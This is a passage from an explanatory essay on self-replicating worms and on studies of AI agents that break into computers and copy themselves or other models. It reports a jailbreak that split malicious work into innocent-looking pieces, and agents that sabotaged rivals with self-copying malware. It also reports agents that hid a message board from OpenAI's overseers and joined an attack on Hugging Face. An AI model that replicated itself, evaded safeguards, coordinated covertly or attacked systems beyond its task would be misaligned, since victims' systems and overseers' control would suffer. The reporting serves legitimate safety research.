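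One of these worms came from a student's mistake and the other from a state's attack, but both spread further than their makers intended. This supports the view that copying is dangerous whoever starts it. What people put into a replicator still matters a great deal, though. The damage differed by a factor of at least a thousand, partly because companies relied on computers far more in 2017 and partly because NotPetya's makers had designed it to destroy data.

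A worm can also do harm just by copying itself. Slammer, which appeared in January 2003, did nothing else. It was only 376 bytes long, and in its first minute the number of infected computers doubled every 8.5 seconds. Within ten minutes it had reached about nine in ten of the computers it could infect, some 75,000 of them. The traffic knocked out thousands of cash machines and forced an emergency call centre near Seattle to switch to paper. Three years earlier, Joy had written that runaway copying on a network was mostly a nuisance, and this was true of Slammer for most people.

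Conficker is the closest thing in software to the stray robot of the pest argument. It infected millions of Windows computers in 2008 and 2009, and its makers then seem to have abandoned it. By some estimates it was still on about half a million computers a decade later. It did little there, so few people had much reason to look for it. A defender of the pest view could fairly cite it as a replicator that nobody controlled or managed to eradicate, and that became a minor nuisance.

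All these worms repeated methods that a person had worked out in advance, which gave defenders a way to stop them. According to Guan and colleagues, a patch for the flaw that NotPetya used had been available for months. Computers with the patch were much safer, but NotPetya also had other ways to spread. A worm that could work out new methods for itself would be harder to stop, and researchers have been testing whether AI can do this.

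### The first tests of AI systems

An AI model consists mainly of its weights, the billions of numbers it learned in training. To replicate autonomously, an AI system has to copy those weights and the software that lets the model act onto another computer, then start them running. The copy then has to be able to do the same.

In December 2024 researchers at Fudan University in Shanghai announced that two models had crossed this "red line". They gave each model ordinary software tools and told it to replicate itself. Meta's Llama succeeded in half of its trials and Alibaba's Qwen in 90 per cent, according to the essay *Have frontier AI systems surpassed the self-replicating red line?*, which also identifies some statistical gaps in the work. In 2025 the group tested 32 AI systems and reported that 11 could replicate themselves, including one small enough to run on a personal computer.

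These results were less alarming than they sounded. The models made running copies of themselves in a separate set of files, and didn't need to break into a computer or pay for one. Anyone who can install software can do that. Still, it was useful to learn that fairly weak models could do it too.

*RepliBench*, a 2025 study by Black, Stickland and colleagues for Britain's AI Security Institute, divided self-replication into four areas and tested AI models on 201 tasks across them. The areas were getting resources, copying out the model's weights, installing them on new computers and staying there. The institute's announcement mentions seven models, while the research summary mentions five. The models were good at navigating the websites of companies that rent out computers. They were much worse at setting themselves up on those computers and keeping their access, and none could do everything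 that replication requires.

### Breaking in and copying

In May 2026, Palisade Research, an AI safety group, published a study that demonstrated the missing steps in the laboratory. AI agents (models that can use tools and act over many steps) broke into a computer, copied a model onto it and started the copy. In some trials the copy then attacked the next computer in a chain. The researchers told the agents to replicate, gave them the tools and directed them to computers with deliberate security holes, according to Live Science's *AI self-replication hacks 'no longer purely theoretical,' study finds*.

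The study's best-known figure is an 81 per cent success rate for Claude Opus 4.6, a model from the AI company Anthropic. An Anthropic model from a year earlier had managed about 5 or 6 per cent. Claude and OpenAI's GPT models have no access to their own weights, so they installed a Qwen model instead of copying themselves, as The Decoder's *AI agents can now hack computers and copy themselves* explains. When Qwen models copied their own weights, the larger one succeeded in 6 to 19 per cent of attempts and a smaller one in 33 per cent. These Qwen results measure self-replication, while the 81 per cent is better evidence of how good AI has become at breaking into computers and installing software.

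In June, the Toronto group led by Guan went further with a worm that carried its own AI model. The model was an unmodified open-weight one (anybody can download it) and ran on a single data-centre chip. In each of 15 trials, the group released the worm on an imitation company network of 33 virtual computers, sealed off from the internet, and left it alone for a week.

On average, the worm took control of about 23 of the 33 computers and set up working copies on about 20. Those copies made further copies, for up to seven generations. If a copy landed on a computer too weak to run the model, it used a model on another infected computer. Each attempt to take over a computer had only a 44 per cent chance of success, but other copies kept trying. If the attempts were independent, at least one in three would succeed about 82 per cent of the time. They were not fully independent, because some computers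 were harder to break into. Even so, the copies together did something that one copy could not do reliably, which is a problem for anyone who judges a machine by what it can do alone.

The worm could also exploit security holes that became public after its model was trained. The researchers included three computers with such holes and gave the worm public information about them. It gained full control in 41 of 67 attempts. Patching one hole would stop a NotPetya-style attack on it everywhere, but this worm could move on to another.

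The researchers made the worm's task easier in several ways. Every computer on the network had at least one known weakness, and none had antivirus software or an active firewall. The worm came with ready-made tools for installing itself, because the model made too many mistakes without them. With those tools, it copied itself onto 88 per cent of the computers it had taken over. For most of the experiment, the model ran on a shared pool of chips that the researchers provided. In a separate test, the worm set up its model on a new chip in 22 of 32 attempts.

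Its growth also differed from the textbook exponential pattern. The number of infected computers rose in a roughly straight line at first and then more slowly, which shows that self-copying does not always lead to exponential growth. A network of 33 computers leaves little room for such growth, though, so this may not tell us much about a larger one.

### Television boxes

Anthropic researchers then asked whether an AI worm would need expensive chips. In *AI models may be capable of self-replicating without access to a datacenter*, published in October, Zhou and Freeman (2026) wrote that small models may be only months away from copying themselves across cheap household gadgets. A worm running on smart ovens and television boxes would have no central point where anyone could switch it off.

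In one of several experiments, they split a Google model with 26 billion parameters, or weights, across 15 Android television boxes that cost about $55 each. No single box had enough memory for the model, but the 15 together could run it (Nolan, *Anthropic says small AI models could soon copy themselves onto everyday devices*, Fortune, 2026). It produced 0.39 tokens (words or parts of words) a second (Wallstreetcn, *Claude团队又搞事*, 2026), so a 100-word paragraph would take about five and a half minutes. People had set up the boxes, so the experiment tested whether the hardware could run the model, not whether the model could copy itself.

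In another experiment, a model with 9 billion parameters got a second small model running on eight of the nine types of hardware tested. An ordinary worm would fail at this step, because every type of device needs different software.

The full test used eight cloud computers set up to behave like Android devices, with a worm on one. GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, reached all eight in four of five trials, and Wallstreetcn reports that it reached seven in the fifth. Smaller models could do most of the steps separately but made mistakes when doing them all in a row. Zhou and Freeman expected small models to catch up with GLM-5.2 by the end of 2026 if they kept improving at their usual rate.

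This case has a limitation like the one in Palisade's study. GLM-5.2 has hundreds of billions of parameters, far too many for a television box, and the model it installed on each computer had only 8 billion, according to Wallstreetcn. GLM-5.2 was a little like Hall's chemical factory, which could build a block factory but not another chemical factory. For the household worm to be a full replicator, the small model would have to be able to do the whole job, and it still lacked that ability.

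When small models left notes for later copies, their success rate at setting up a model on a new device rose from 45 per cent in the first generation to as much as 84 per cent in later ones. The copies improved within a few generations, without mutation or selection, because each could read what its predecessors had found out. Living things cannot pass on what they learn through their genes. A self-replicating robot with a capable AI system could presumably keep notes too, and its descendants might not need many generations to benefit.

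Critics thought Anthropic had overstated its case. Nolan quotes Gregory Kurtzer, the founder of the operating system Rocky Linux, who pointed out that the researchers' own software launched the AI programs, that their instructions were to spread, and that the target computers required no password. "The experiment was engineered to succeed", he wrote. Wright (2026), in *AI Could Soon Feed On Smart Devices Like a ‘Digital Slime Mold’*, reports that Marco Figueroa, a security researcher at Mozilla, called the work marketing. Wright also notes that Anthropic described the break-in stage of one test as trivial and the result as an upper bound on what would happen in the real world.

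Kurtzer is right that the experiment, which used unlocked computers, didn't test whether an AI worm could get into locked ones. But the Toronto worm had to break into every computer it infected, using a model that fitted on one chip, and many household gadgets have very poor security. Anthropic agrees that a full replicator of this kind is still theoretical. The disagreement is mostly about how long it will stay that way, and the jump from 5 to 81 per cent in a year makes it unwise to assume the remaining gaps will last.

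### Size and speed

Software supports the first step of the pest argument, that whatever a replicator carries slows its copying. Slammer was 376 bytes. The model in Palisade's study was about 119 gigabytes, some 300 million times as large, and would take about 16 minutes to send over a one-gigabit connection. Experts told Live Science that moving files of that size around a company's network would also create a lot of suspicious traffic.

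Zhou and Freeman expect the number of household devices infected by a worm to double in days. If it doubled every three days, one infected device would become two million in about nine weeks. That would be very fast for a robot, but it is very slow for a worm and would give security companies time to notice. Zhou and Freeman still think removing the worm completely would be hard.

Spreading this widely would yield only a modest amount of computing power. Kimwolf, a criminal network built by people, controlled more than two million devices at its peak, most of them cheap television boxes and routers. Wallstreetcn reports Anthropic's estimate that two million such devices could run about 133,000 copies of a model, with a combined output equal to about 40 of Nvidia's H100 data-centre chips. An H100 rents for roughly $17,000 a year, going by figures in the newsletter of Anthropic co-founder Jack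 Clark (Clark, in *Import AI 467*), so a criminal could rent the same computing power for about $700,000 a year. Stolen computing power is free, and no rental company can turn it off, but it would be poorly suited to an AI system that needed to think quickly.

Some AI agents could avoid the problem of size by copying themselves without copying the model they run on. *Personality self-replicators* discusses agents such as those built with OpenClaw, a popular program that lets a language model act on its own for long periods. Each agent is distinguished by a handful of text files, about 50 kilobytes in all. An agent could copy those files to a rented computer and keep using a model that a company hosts. The files are over two million times smaller than the Palisade model, but the agent stops if the company closes the account. It could switch to an open-weight model, but would then have to carry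 or find one.

### Whether this is a separate danger

In a 2024 analysis of "rogue replication", METR, Cotra's evaluation group, set out the case for treating self-copying AI as a danger on its own. In the scenario, copies of a stolen or published model earn money, perhaps through online fraud, and spend it on computing power to run more copies. METR found no decisive barrier to the number of copies growing very large. As with a stray robot, there would be no owner to arrest, and METR thought the authorities might struggle to shut the copies down if they were spread across many hidden locations.

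Many security researchers worry more about criminals. Jeff Watkins, of the consultancy NorthStar Intelligence, told Live Science that the realistic near-term concern was people using AI agents to speed up familiar attacks, and that self-replication was probably less urgent than ransomware or stolen passwords. Another expert described Palisade's system as "a worm with a planner attached". In Futurism's *Be Fruitful and Multiply*, a security specialist said malware had been spreading copies of itself for decades, but as far as he knew, nobody had yet done it in the wild with a language model running on the infected computers.

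According to a September 2025 study that Live Science also mentions, an agent's ability to copy itself does not make it dangerous, and its goals, how long it can keep going and what it has access to matter much more. This is the same argument as the third view about robots, applied to programs.

A criminal can already use GLM-5.3, an AI model that anybody can download, to attack a hospital without the model copying itself. *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, September 2026) reports that the model, the successor to the one in Anthropic's test, can work out a complete attack on its own. In simulated tests, simple tricks got past its safeguards between 64 and 100 per cent of the time. Fasano and colleagues work for Anthropic, which competes with the model's developer, Z.ai, but the American government's AI testing centre also rated the model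 the most capable of its kind at cyber tasks.

Still, a criminal's tool can also be a rogue replicator. The Toronto worm would suit a criminal very well, because each new infection costs the attacker nothing, and it would keep spreading if the criminal went to prison. People who worry about misuse and people who worry about replication should both want to keep it off the internet.

OpenAI and Anthropic have both given self-replication lower priority in their safety policies. OpenAI's first Preparedness Framework, the 2023 document that sets out which dangers it tests for, included self-replication under "model autonomy", one of four categories it tracked. The April 2025 version moved it to "research categories", which cover abilities that could cause severe harm but do not yet meet the company's conditions for tracking. Anthropic's 2023 policy made autonomous replication one of the triggers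 for stricter safeguards. In October 2024, Anthropic replaced that trigger with a checkpoint for more testing and based its firm thresholds on whether a model could do AI research or greatly speed it up.

Both of those revisions came before the year in which the success rate rose, so their timing does not support the claim in Live in the Future's *AI Self-Replication Jumped from 6% to 81% in One Year* that companies relaxed their rules as the rate went up. A kinder reading is that the companies decided copying mattered less than what a model could do. The results since then are a decent reason to reconsider the question, and Anthropic at least is still studying it.

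### Who began the harm

People started nearly all the harm described so far. Morris released his worm, and Russian officers released NotPetya. In the experiments, researchers told the AI systems to spread. People also directed the best-documented misuse of AI agents, a spying campaign in which a hacking group used Claude. Anthropic disclosed the campaign in November 2025. Anderson describes in *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* how the group got around Claude's safeguards by splitting the work into pieces that each looked innocent.

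Two cases from the summer of 2026 are harder to classify. In the first, an experiment, researchers gave three copies of the same AI model access to one computer and asked each to rewrite the same program in a different programming language. None had any information about the others. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) calls the result a turf war. The agents quickly treated each other's work as deliberate sabotage and began to sabotage it in return. They locked each other's accounts, wrote programs that hunted down and killed their rivals' programs, and disguised their own as a rival's. Some of the programs they released were malware that copied itself.

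The people involved had assigned conflicting tasks, but they had not asked the agents to write malware or fight. Anthropic says it designed the test after seeing something similar in ordinary use. The agents wrote small self-copying programs to finish a routine office task, but did not copy themselves.

These agents' behavior is relevant to the claim that attacking people would never help a stray robot. They turned aggressive because something kept undoing their work. A robot that ran on a similar AI system and kept losing its copies to trappers might do the same, even if evolution had not made it hostile.

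Anthropic ran 120 trials with each model. With Mythos 5, one of its most capable, 98 per cent of trials ended in a truce, in which the agents typically cleaned up their malware and asked for a human to step in. Most trials with two older models ended by force or never settled. Some of the stronger models, though, locked out their rivals before making peace with them.

The second case was real. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking skills broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI's researchers later explained that the agents had built a hidden message board out of file names in an internal system and used it to coordinate. Some called themselves a swarm. Anderson quotes one agent's reasoning that it should continue the attack because its peers were doing so. METR, which investigated, found that about 1,200 agents had used the board and about 700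 had joined the attack.

OpenAI had started the agents itself, and the published accounts do not describe any of them making another, so this was not replication. A plan, along with tips for carrying it out, spread from one agent to others that were already running. At one point OpenAI cleared the message board without noticing what it was, and the agents set it up again. A thousand agents with a shared purpose were a serious problem even though humans controlled their number the whole time.

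Responsibility for the break-in is clearer than the motives behind it. OpenAI had switched off its monitoring for these tests and was using models it had made less likely to refuse hacking tasks, but it did not intend an attack on another company. The case fits neither of the pest argument's two categories, the malicious person and the mindless stray, because the people were careless rather than malicious and the machines were far from mindless.

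Clark suggests that people may eventually release their own AI agents onto the internet to act like white blood cells against hostile ones. A worm called Welchia was a crude version of this. In August 2003 it spread through Windows computers, deleting a harmful worm called Blaster and installing Microsoft's patch. It also generated so much traffic that it disrupted Air Canada's check-in desks and the US Navy's internal network. Whoever wrote it may have meant well, but it is not an encouraging precedent for Kurzweil's idea of fighting replicators with replicators.

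### From programs to robots

A program can also spread through robots that people have already built, which avoids the need for imported parts. The number of robots an attacker controls can then double as fast as the program can reach new ones.

In September 2025 two security researchers, Andreas Makris and Kevin Finisterre, showed that this was possible with robots from Unitree, the Chinese company that had signed the pledge against weaponised robots. They published a flaw in the Bluetooth system that owners use to connect several of its robot dogs and humanoids to Wi-Fi. The flaw let anyone within range take complete control of a robot. An infected robot could find and infect other Unitree robots nearby with no person involved. The researchers said they first contacted Unitree in May and that the company had stopped replying by July. After they went public, Unitree said it had fixed most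 of the problems and would send out updates.

There is no sign that anyone used the flaw to build a robot worm. Bluetooth usually reaches only a few tens of metres, so a worm would have spread easily within a warehouse or laboratory but hardly at all between towns, unless someone moved an infected robot. If robots update their software over the internet, an attacker who got into the update system could infect them however far apart they were.

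For now, a worm of this kind would follow a fixed method, as NotPetya did. But the hardware that Zhou and Freeman's small model handled included one of Nvidia's Jetson computers, which many robot makers use to control their machines. A robot with enough computing power to run a capable AI model for its owner could run one for a worm too. RAND's proposal that robots should accept new software only while plugged in at an authorised station would greatly slow such a worm if it had to enter the same way as updates. The Unitree flaw was in the Wi-Fi setup, so a rule about updates alone would not have stopped it.
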